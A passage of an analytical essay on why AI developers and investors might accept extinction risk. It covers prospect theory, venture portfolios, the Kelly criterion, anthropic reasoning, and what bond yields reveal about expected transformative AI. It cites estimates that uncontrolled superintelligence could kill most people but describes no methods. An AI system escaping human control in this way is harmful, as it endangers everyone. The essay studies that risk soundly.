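Aspirations can still increase risk-taking when death is possible. In the toy example, a developer's life is worth 1 now and 1.1 after success, and they accept up to a 9.1% risk of death. Suppose the prospect theory formula applied to their wellbeing as it does to money, which is a large assumption. If they measured gains and losses from their present life, the maximum risk they would accept would fall to about 5.5%. If they measured from the success they hoped for, it would rise to about 12%. Changing the reference point alone would more than double the risk they would accept.

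Even people who feel behind may avoid a small chance of a very large loss. When Kahneman and Tversky asked 66 people to choose between a 45% chance of losing 6,000 pounds and a 90% chance of losing 3,000, 92% chose the larger, less likely loss. When the chances fell to 0.1% and 0.2%, 70% chose the smaller loss. Prospect theory explains this by assuming that people give tiny probabilities too much weight. A founder who feels like a failure might therefore take a desperate business gamble and still refuse a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone.

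Past gains may also change what people believe about the odds. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, studied investors at a Dutch bank and in experiments, and found that those who more often sold investments at a gain were overconfident in their ability. Gödker and colleagues think this is because people judge their skill by the gains and losses they have realised, rather than by how their whole portfolio has done. By that measure, an investor who sells winners and keeps losers will look skilled even if the whole portfolio has done poorly.

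These experiments studied private investors, and nobody has run similar ones on the founders of AI companies. But if founders learn in the same way, overconfidence could be more dangerous than the house-money effect, because it would affect even someone who values their life highly. The developer in the toy example would refuse a 20% risk of death, but would go ahead if a string of successful launches convinced them that the risk was only 5%.

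## Venture capital portfolios and a loss that cannot be diversified

*Venture capital* funds buy stakes in young companies and expect to lose money on most of them. One such firm, Khosla Ventures, was an early investor in OpenAI. Backing long shots makes sense for ordinary start-ups, but it is dangerous when a company's failure could kill everyone.

### Why venture funds seek extreme outcomes

In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) examined American companies that first received venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but they produced about half of the total payout. Kerr and colleagues had to estimate what many companies were worth when they were sold or closed, though the result held under a wide range of assumptions.

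Investors can't easily tell in advance which companies will succeed. In 1999, Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google, a stake worth more than $4 billion by 2005. Another firm, Bessemer, had turned Google down. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1.

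Venture investors earn very large returns when they back one of the most successful companies. According to Lerner and Nanda, fewer than 0.5% of new American firms have venture backing, but seven of the world's eight most valuable listed companies in May 2020 had received it early on.

Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Eleven fail completely, eight return twice their stake and one returns 20 times its stake. The fund gets back $180 million on its $100 million. Without the one big winner, it would have got back $80 million, a loss. Missing that company would have cost the fund far more than backing another failure, which can lose only $5 million.

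A fund may prefer a long shot to a safe company. A company certain to double a $5 million stake returns $10 million. A company with a 10% chance of returning 30 times the stake, and otherwise nothing, returns $15 million on average. Someone who could back only one company might reasonably choose the safe one. But if the fund backs 20 independent long shots, the chance that all of them fail is only 12%, and a single success pays $150 million.

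The strategy works because limited liability caps the loss on each company, one company's failure doesn't usually cause another's, and the fund survives to profit from its winners and invest again.

Funds also use small investments as tests. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project is worth $890 more than it costs. The test is therefore worth up to $89, even though it will probably lead the investor to drop the project.

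### When one failure destroys the whole portfolio

Now suppose each of the 20 companies is building an AI system with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone. The chance that none of them does is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In the other 18% of cases, the investors die along with everyone else, so gains at the other companies can't offset the loss.

Extinction removes every condition that made the strategy sensible. The loss is no longer limited to $5 million, one company's failure destroys all the others, and nobody is left to invest again. A developer can learn a lot from small models and controlled experiments, but if the decisive test is the launch itself, nobody will survive a bad result to learn from it.

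Spreading the money more widely makes this worse. The table shows what happens if the fund splits its $100 million among different numbers of long shots, assuming none of them would exist without its money.

| Companies | Stake in each | Chance of a financial loss if everyone survives | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 90% | 1% |
| 20 | $5 million | 12% | 18% |
| 100 | $1 million | 0.8% | 63% |

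In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that an insurer who covers twice as many ships can also lose twice as much. Dividing the risks among more people is what makes each owner safer. A fund can divide a $100 million loss into hundredths, but each company's system would kill everyone however little the fund had invested in it.

Independence, which usually makes a portfolio safer, also raises the chance of extinction here, because each new company adds a separate chance of disaster. If the 20 systems could only fail together, the chance of extinction would be 1% instead of 18%.

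An investor might still accept an 18% risk, since an average consumer with log utility would accept up to 54% for a thousandfold rise in consumption. But, as with Häggström's series of releases, that limit applies to the combined risk of the whole portfolio, not to each company separately.

### Repeated bets and the Kelly criterion

A similar problem arises when someone makes risky bets one after another. Suppose a person with $100 can bet repeatedly on a coin flip, with a 51% chance of doubling their stake and a 49% chance of losing it. If they stake everything each time, their expected wealth rises by 2% a round and reaches about $122 after ten rounds. But they have only a 0.12% chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with $102,400, and a 99.88% chance of ending with nothing.

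*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes how John Kelly dealt with this problem in 1956. Kelly saw that a gambler who maximises expected wealth will bet everything and risk total ruin, and proposed maximising the long-run growth rate instead. If *p* is the chance of winning and *f* the fraction of their wealth the gambler stakes, that growth rate is

*p* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

*A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* gives the *Kelly criterion* for a double-or-nothing bet: the best stake is a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the gambler's wealth, where *p* is the chance of winning. With a 51% chance, the best stake is 2% of their wealth each time.

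The next table shows what would happen to $100 over 1,000 rounds. The median is the middle result, which half of gamblers would match or beat.

| Share of wealth staked each round | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $149 | $122 |
| 10% | $737 | $5 |
| 100% | About $40 billion | Nothing |

The larger stakes raise the average because a few gamblers become fantastically rich, while almost everybody else loses nearly everything.

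A Kelly gambler never stakes everything unless winning is certain. Nobody can follow that rule when launching a system that might cause extinction, because the bet can't be limited to a fraction of humanity. Someone who applied the rule literally to their own life would refuse any risk of death, even the risk of crossing a road. The Kelly criterion is therefore a poor guide to how much extinction risk to accept, but it does show how a bet with an excellent average payoff can lead almost certainly to ruin.

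### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson argued for decades that rational people need not follow Kelly's rule. Ziemba (2016) defends the rule in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* but agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct.

The main objection is that the rule maximises expected utility only for people with log utility. In the coin game, someone with the square-root utility curve should stake about 4% of their wealth, and someone with *γ* at 2 should stake about 1%. A risk-neutral person should stake everything. That choice is consistent despite near-certain ruin, because the person values the tiny chance of a huge fortune enough to make up for it.

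A long series of bets doesn't remove the disagreement. Samuelson argues in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (reprinted in 2011) that maximising growth need not come close to maximising everyone's expected utility, even in the long run. Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 favourable bets, each returning an average of $1.14 for every dollar staked. Across 1,000 trials, gamblers who started with $1,000 and followed Kelly's rule finished with a median of $17,269 and a minimum of $18.

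*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* defends maximising growth on the grounds that a gambler lives through a single sequence of bets and can't go back. An average across many possible gamblers may therefore be a bad guide to what happens to any one of them. The paper also warns that people can justify reckless behaviour by choosing a convenient utility curve. The warning is fair, but it doesn't prove that everyone must have log utility.

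The 0.12% figure also applies only to a series of bets. Someone who stakes everything once and then stops has a 51% chance of doubling their money. A developer who expects to make only one decisive launch could argue that the 0.12% figure doesn't apply to them either.

A developer who wins one such bet might not stop there. Samuelson offered colleagues a coin toss that would pay $200 if they won and cost them $100 if they lost. One refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred. Samuelson proved that this was inconsistent if the colleague would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth he might reach. He would refuse the hundredth toss when it came, so the ninety-ninth would be the last, and he would refuse that too, and so on back to the first. Conversely, someone who would accept the bet at any level of wealth has no reason to stop after winning once.

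### Doubling the Earth

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, a 2022 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a much larger version of this bet. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at the time and planned to give most of his money away. He agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian and said he felt very strongly that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare.

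Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths could not affect each other, since people might eventually have settled the second planet anyway. On that assumption, he was willing to consider "the pure hypothetical".

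Cowen objected that repeated play would "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence. The St. Petersburg paradox is that few people would pay much to play a coin game whose expected payout is infinite. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence". He never gave a plain yes, but his answers imply that he would keep playing.

Ten rounds would leave an average of 1.22 Earths, with a 99.88% chance that none remained. Playing once makes sense only if the second Earth would be worth at least 96% as much as the first (1 ÷ 0.51 − 1). A utilitarian could therefore refuse if they thought extra worlds added less and less value, or if they thought people would eventually fill the second planet anyway. Bankman-Fried's first condition mattered because of this second reason.

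A selfish person would refuse too, because a distant copy of the Earth wouldn't benefit them and they would face a 49% chance of death. Bankman-Fried's answer is therefore closer to Hendrycks's worry about utilitarians who would risk human extinction to create a better cosmos. It doesn't show how a large private prize leads people to gamble.

One conversation about an imaginary game is also weak evidence of how someone would act. FTX collapsed ten months later. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had interviewed Bankman-Fried about his high-risk approach, withdrew its endorsement of him as a positive example.

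### What a record of survival can show

Someone who has taken many risks and survived may conclude that the risks were small. Investors make a similar mistake when they study only the funds that still exist. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) cites estimates that leaving out failed funds overstates average annual returns by one to two percentage points. Researchers can correct this by finding the failed funds' records, but nobody can do the same for extinction, because anyone who checks the record lives in a world that survived.

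Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate deadly risks. The paper is mainly about natural disasters such as supervolcanoes. Suppose 200 planets each had a 50% chance of an eruption, and each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. About 100 planets would have no eruption, and about ten would survive one. Only about 9% of the 110 surviving planets would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%.

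Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence. If eruptions were that common and deadly, a planet would be very unlikely to survive for long, so a planet with a long history probably faces a low risk. Thomas argues that this offsets the bias, and that the historical record is reliable after all. Thomas compares two studies of people who reach 100 on a Mediterranean diet. Their survival is weak evidence about the diet if the researcher went looking for centenarians, but strong evidence if the researcher picked young people at random and they all reached 100. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) also treats one person's survival as some evidence that many people survived.

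This is a strong reply, but it helps much less when the record is short. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each AI launch carries a 2% or a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. On Thomas's view, ten safe launches would lower the probability that the higher figure is right only from 50% to 45%, because even at 2% there was an 82% chance of surviving all ten. After 200 safe launches, that probability would fall to about 2%. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, it would stay at 50% in both cases, because survivors would see a clean record whichever figure was true.

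So even on Thomas's more optimistic view, ten safe launches can't show that the risk was small. The calculation also assumes that every launch is equally dangerous. If each model is more capable than the last, earlier successes may be weak evidence about the next one. Thomas agrees that people have little evidence to rely on when a new technology creates a new kind of catastrophe.

### What investors have said

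Some investors don't believe the danger is real. Fortune (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, regarded AI "doomers" as conspiracy theorists in tinfoil hats. His firm's website describes OpenAI as the company best placed to build "beneficial, human-aligned intelligence", so the firm presents safety as part of the reason to invest.

The usual portfolio strategy still works if such investors are right. If each of the 20 companies had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the risk from the whole portfolio would be only about 1 in 50,000. An investor who wrongly believed the risk was this low would back all 20 with a clear conscience, like the developer who underestimates the danger.

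Other investors set the question aside because it doesn't help them choose investments. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, said that as an investor he was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures. His example was CrowdStrike, whose faulty software update wiped out a large part of its market value. The article adds that extinction is hard to hedge and that investors can do little about it.

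That is reasonable for someone choosing among existing shares, whose purchase probably won't change whether anyone builds a dangerous system. A venture fund can have more influence, because a young company may not survive without its money. The fund can't diversify away the risk of extinction, but it can refuse to fund the gamble or make safety a condition of its investment.

Investors may also discourage founders from acting on their own fears. According to Fortune (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to stop racing, but that investors would immediately remove any who stopped alone. This applies less to founders who control their boards. If he is right about the others, a chief executive who stopped for fear of extinction could be replaced by someone less worried.

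## What financial markets can and cannot say about extinction

An investor who fears a crash can buy a contract that pays out if share prices fall. Nobody can usefully buy one that pays out after human extinction, because neither the buyer nor the seller would be alive. Share prices leave out most of the harm for the same reason. Interest rates could in principle reveal a fear of extinction, but so many other things move them that they reveal very little.

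### Why traders can't insure against extinction

Suppose one trader puts the chance that AI kills everyone next year at 10%, and another at 0.1%. If they disagreed this much about a hurricane, the worried trader could pay the other $5 for a promise of $100 if the hurricane came. By their own estimates, the promise would be worth $10 on average to the buyer and would cost the seller 10 cents on average, so both would expect to gain. But a promise of $100 after extinction is worth nothing to either of them, so the worried trader wouldn't buy it at any price, and the other trader could sell any number of them without risk.

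Two traders who disagree about the risk of extinction can bet on it if the money changes hands before the disaster. The calm trader gives the worried one $100 now and gets $105 back in a year if everyone is alive. If the worried trader puts the chance of extinction that year at 10% and the calm trader puts it at 0.1%, the worried trader expects to repay $94.50 and the calm trader expects to receive about $104.90. This bet is a loan, which is why economists look for signs of fear of extinction in interest rates.

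In a January 2023 essay, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an extreme example. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 without interest expects to repay only $5 on average. That person would want to keep borrowing unless the interest rate reached 100%, which would raise the average repayment to $10.

Borrowing lets a trader who fears extinction spend more beforehand, but it takes no money from the company creating the danger. Charging the company in advance would require a rule, such as compulsory insurance or a mandatory deposit before launch.

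### What a share price leaves out

Extinction makes every financial asset worthless at once. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) note in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that shares and bonds would both return minus 100%.

Suppose a share in an AI company will pay $110 next year if the company doesn't launch a risky system. If it does launch, the share will pay $120 if the launch succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the chance of failure is 10%. A government bond will pay $100 to anyone alive to collect it. For simplicity, suppose also that investors care only about average payouts and don't mind waiting a year.

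| What the company does | Share price today | Bond price today | Share price ÷ bond price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | $110 | $100 | 1.10 |
| Launches, with a 10% risk of bankruptcy | $108 | $100 | 1.08 |
| Launches, with a 10% risk of extinction | $108 | $90 | 1.20 |

Both launches lower the share price by $2, because shareholders lose the same payout whether the company fails or humanity goes extinct. The price includes no deduction for 8 billion deaths. The launch that might kill everyone looks like a success when measured against bonds, because the share gains 9% relative to them.

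Andrews and Farboodi (2026) show in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that for any two assets that pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on the futures in which somebody is alive and still has a use for money.

A manager who sold shares before the launch would lose the $2 if other investors understood the danger. A manager who had to hold them until afterwards would either be dead or sell at $120. A bonus for beating the market wouldn't charge the manager for the danger, because other companies' share prices would have fallen too. Pay in shares can therefore charge a manager for the lost payout, but not for the deaths of other people.

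### The saving rule

The *real interest rate* is the return on lending after inflation. To see how fear of extinction could affect it, suppose someone gives up a dollar of spending and lends it for a year at a real rate *r*. They get back 1 + *r* dollars, but each of those dollars is worth less to them than a dollar today. Impatience reduces its value by a fraction *ρ*. There is also a chance *h* that everyone will be dead, which would make the repayment worthless. If the lender's consumption grows by *g*, an extra dollar will matter less to them, by an amount that depends on *γ*, the curvature of their utility.

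People stop wanting to lend more or less when the repayment is worth exactly the dollar they gave up:

(1 + *r*)(1 − *ρ*)(1 − *h*)(1 + *g*)⁻ᵞ = 1

When the percentages are small, this is very close to

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

If the interest rate were lower, people would rather borrow and spend than save. They can't all borrow at once, because somebody has to lend, so the rate rises until the amount people want to borrow matches the amount others want to lend.

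Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1. The rule then gives these rates:

| Expected growth | Yearly extinction hazard | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 3% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 4% | None | 5% |
| 10% | None | 11% |
| 2% | 8% | 11% |

A rate of 5% could therefore mean that people expect a 2% yearly chance of extinction or that they expect growth to double, and nobody can tell which from the rate alone. Andrews and Farboodi call the extreme cases "doom" and "bliss". If AI let everyone consume as much as they wanted, an extra dollar would be of no use, just as it would be if everyone were dead, so both prospects have the same effect on bond prices.

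Fear of a lesser disaster instead lowers interest rates, because people who expect to survive it save more to live on afterwards. Uncertainty about growth also lowers rates. In a standard version of the rule, it subtracts ½*γ*² times the variance of growth. If *γ* is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is ten percentage points, the rate falls by two points. AI could easily make people more hopeful, more afraid of extinction and more uncertain at once, and the rate might then hardly move.

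Share prices are harder still to interpret. If a company's dividends grow with the economy forever, its shares are worth one year's dividend divided by *r* − *g*. With *γ* at 2 and no extinction risk, the shares are worth about 33 times the dividend if growth is 2%, but only nine times if growth is 10%, because the interest rate rises more than dividend growth does. With *γ* at 1, growth doesn't change this multiple. Chow and colleagues add that a government might seize the profits from a transformative AI, or an unlisted company might build it. A high price for an AI company's shares also isn't evidence about extinction, since those shares pay only if the technology turns out well.

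### Comparing the rule with real interest rates

Chow and colleagues used the rule to ask whether investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They started from a well-known forecast that gave such AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising in steps to 4%. They assumed it had a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising economic growth to 30% a year.

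With *γ* at 1, these beliefs imply a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expects transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either didn't expect transformative AI soon or were making a very expensive mistake.

In this model, the rate depends much more on when AI arrives than on whether it is deadly. An even chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to the 30-year rate. Increasing the chance that the AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The low rates of 2022 were therefore evidence against a widespread belief in early transformative AI, whether safe or deadly, but almost no evidence of how dangerous investors thought it would be.

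The argument depends on interest rates responding to expected growth, and economists had found mixed evidence that they do. In a later paper, Chow and colleagues measured real rates more directly, using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Across the countries that issue these bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. They extended the comparison to as many as 89 countries by using ordinary bonds and professional forecasts of inflation. In this larger sample, the link was positive but only about a third as strong, and expected growth accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in rates.

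According to Andrews and Farboodi, a June 2026 version of the paper still finds that medium-term real rates rise with expected growth. This is reasonable evidence that the growth term belongs in the rule, but other factors plainly affect real rates far more from year to year.

There is much less evidence for the extinction term, because nobody has a reliable record of how extinction risk has changed. Chow and colleagues rely mostly on studies of ordinary mortality. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s suggested that people saved less where fear of nuclear war was greater.

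These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But a patient with a diagnosis has much firmer information than an investor reading arguments about AI, and a patient who saves less has no effect on national interest rates.

### Bond yields when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi studied how investors reacted to news rather than the general level of interest rates. A bond's *yield* is the yearly return from buying it at today's price and holding it until the borrower repays it, so yields fall when prices rise. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

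To check whether this was chance, they repeatedly picked random dates from the same years and measured the changes around them. For the 15 trading days before and after a release, chance alone would produce a change this large about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. They counted a release as good news about progress if forecasters expected general AI sooner after it. Yields fell mainly around the 17 good-news releases and didn't change significantly around the other 13. Someone who fears extinction might consider those 17 releases bad news, since the label reflects only how soon forecasters expected general AI.

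Taken literally, the saving rule implies that yields fell because investors came to expect slower growth, or a lower chance of doom or bliss. Either would be a strange response to evidence of faster progress. The size of the change is also hard to believe. If doom and bliss were the whole explanation, their combined yearly probability would have fallen by almost three percentage points over the 30 releases. Investors would have had to begin with a yearly estimate of at least 3%, or nearly 60% over 30 years, when the real interest rate was under 2%.

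Another of their tests suggests that changing fears of extinction can't be the whole explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day would both become worthless after extinction. A change in the probability of extinction should therefore move their prices in the same proportion. Around the releases, the ordinary bonds outperformed the protected ones at maturities of about nine years and longer, so investors must have changed their minds about something else too, perhaps future inflation.

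The 2025 version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered 15 release events in 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found a similar fall in yields but did not separate good news from bad. It suggested that the releases might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effects. The 2026 version gives much more weight to explanations in which growth expectations rise while yields fall, and concludes only that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously.

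The result also depends on which models are included. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 models, about half of them *open-weight*, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, and the effect across all the models was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from it, or the release dates may have coincided with other news. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, which casts some doubt on Andrews and Farboodi's division into good and bad news.

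### Other reasons for rates to rise or fall

Falling yields could reflect optimism about the American government's finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, makes this case. Faster growth brings in far more tax but raises government spending only slightly. The paper estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully allowed for this. Yields fell much less than that around AI releases, so a little optimism would be enough to explain the fall.

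They warn that Congress might give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s. Some direct evidence also counts against their explanation. If investors had come to see American debt as safer, the price of insuring it against default should have dropped, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign that it did.

Competition for wealth could raise interest rates even if nobody feared extinction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI eventually does all the work and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns when the technology arrives, so households compete to buy capital. Those who lend money instead give up part of their future share, and they demand one-year interest rates of 10% to 16% in return, compared with about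 3% without this competition.

These figures assume that productivity grows by 30% a year once the AI arrives. The model does not include extinction, so even a rate of 16% would not by itself be evidence that anyone feared it.

Maresca has since described how AI could lower interest rates instead. In a 2026 model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. People who hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more. Both models could describe the same technology, and economists can't choose between them by looking at interest rates alone.

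Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI produces new goods that people badly want, such as a cure for ageing, an extra dollar might stay valuable even as people become much richer. Chow and colleagues accept that expected growth might not raise interest rates in that case, although fear of extinction still would.

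### Why investors might ignore a danger they believe in

Few people seem to borrow heavily to spend the money before doomsday, and the saving rule doesn't imply that they should. Suppose someone with log utility earns $100,000 this year, will earn the same next year if alive, and can borrow without interest. If they see a 50% chance of extinction before then, they should borrow about $33,000. Borrowing more would leave them too poor if the world survived. At a 2% chance, they should borrow only about $1,000, and many people wouldn't bother.

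Large investors respond to much smaller differences, but some of them have no reason to care about extinction. A pension fund buys bonds to pay its members in the future. It will owe nothing if they are all dead, but it must still be able to pay them if they survive, so a higher chance of extinction doesn't reduce the number of bonds it needs.

Traders who believe that others underestimate AI could bet that interest rates will rise. Chow and colleagues calculated in 2023 that a three-percentage-point rise would cut the price of a fund holding very long-term bonds by about 60%, making a large profit for anyone who had bet against it. But traders benefit only if other investors change their minds early enough for them to spend the money. They would die before collecting if a catastrophe came overnight, and would have only a year to use the profit if the warning came a year ahead. Traders who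 correctly expect universal abundance would also benefit little, because money would no longer be much use by the time they won.

Chow and colleagues reply that someone who refuses to bet for this reason must expect both a very sudden catastrophe and investors who fail to see it coming. They also point out that people can benefit from cheap loans now, whether or not rates ever rise. This is a good answer for someone with a secure income and a lender willing to wait decades. It does less to show that prices are right. People usually trust prices because informed traders profit by correcting them, and here that profit may be worthless or never come.

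### Real yields in late 2026

Real interest rates have risen substantially since the 2023 essay. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.95% above inflation in early December (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*), up from 1.84% at a November 2025 auction (Enna 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). The 30-year real yield reached 3.05% in July 2026, which *3% Real TIPS Yields* (Advisor Perspectives 2026) describes as the highest since the Treasury brought the bond back in 2010, though below the 4.40% peak of 1998 to 2001.

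Anyone who followed the essay's advice and bet on rising rates has probably made money, whether or not they were right about the cause. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates, not expected inflation, but this doesn't tell us whether AI was the cause. 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026), a machine-written Chinese market report, points to heavy government and corporate borrowing and the conflict between the United States and Iran. It also notes that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time since 2023. Some of the corporate borrowing may be for AI, which would raise rates even if nobody expected extinction or abundance.

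Current yields are far too low to suggest that most investors expect disaster soon. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is about 6.7% a year. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate would then be near 10%.

Real yields can't show whether investors fear a chance of extinction as low as 10% within a decade, roughly what Evan Hubinger has suggested. That is about 1% a year and would add about one percentage point to the yield. Ten-year real yields rose by slightly more than that in the past year, but the rise has several ordinary explanations, so it could have happened whether investors had come to share Hubinger's estimate or ignored it completely.

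Higher interest rates would also be a poor way to discipline an AI developer. If one company's plans added a percentage point to everyone's yearly risk of death, the company might pay one point more on its loans, but so would every other borrower.

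## What the leaders of AI companies have said, held and done

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, have all warned that AI could end in catastrophe, and all three are still building it. The argument from private gain can explain this only if success is worth a great deal to them personally (premise 2) and they weigh their own outcomes far above other people's (premise 3).

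### Estimates of the danger

People often quote leaders' risk estimates side by side, as if they all measured the same thing.

| Who | When | What they estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 2011 | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10% to 25% |
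| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Elon Musk | Reported in 2026 | AI catastrophe, not further defined | Up to 20% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | 2026 | Human extinction within ten years | Over 10% |

The first two come from interviews that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, and Axios reports the other three. Only Legg and Hubinger were clearly talking about extinction. Amodei's figures could include a disaster that he would survive. If a third of such disasters would kill him, a 25% estimate implies about an 8% chance of death, slightly less than the developer in the toy example would accept. If all of them would kill him, his chance of death is 25%, nearly three times the developer's limit.

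Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that if companies build superintelligence without better ways of aligning it, people will permanently lose control of it, and he thinks most people could then die. He did not say how likely companies are to build it that way.

Altman's public view has changed more than once. In a February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a November 2023 interview, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. By September 2026, he was talking about pausing at new levels of capability so that safety work could catch up. He may have been responding to new evidence each time, but OpenAI's commercial interests changed over the same years, so his statements are weak evidence of what he privately believes.

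Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has been more consistently relaxed. In April 2024, he said nothing the industry would work on in the next year was close to posing an existential risk.

### The reasons they give for continuing

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of a "real danger" of damage to civilisation as a whole. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also described humanity as entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". Musk similarly said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI because he didn't want to make *The Terminator* real, but then concluded that it was happening with or without him and he would "rather be a participant".

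If these leaders are right that AI is coming anyway, even those who dread it add little to their own risk by joining in. Musk also said that if AI turned out badly for humanity, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone who feels that way has less to fear from a slow catastrophe, because part of what they want is to watch. But if AI is coming anyway, Musk could watch without building it, so his curiosity explains his calm better than it explains his participation.

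Developers also say that China will build the technology if they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this is the developers' real motive, because someone who feared both outcomes would at least raise the idea of a treaty. The criticism was fair in 2025 but is weaker now that several of these leaders have called for a joint slowdown.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI researchers have become used to enormous risks. They point out that bridge engineers usually aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years, while AI researchers casually exchange double-digit percentage estimates of the risk from AI.

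### What they own

| Leader | Financial stake | Type | Shareholder votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | About 1.4% of the company each | Almost all ordinary shares | 50.1% between them |
| Sam Altman | A tiny indirect holding in OpenAI | No direct stake | None from shares of his own |
| Elon Musk | About 4.3 billion SpaceX shares, plus 1.3 billion he must earn | Ordinary shares and an option-like award | 85.1% before the June 2026 listing |
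| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta shares with extra votes | Ordinary shares | About 60% |

Anthropic's co-founders were worth about $20 billion each when the company listed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts Amodei's holding at 240.6 million shares, including about 2.2 million options. The options are less than 1% of the total, so his wealth falls roughly in line with the share price.

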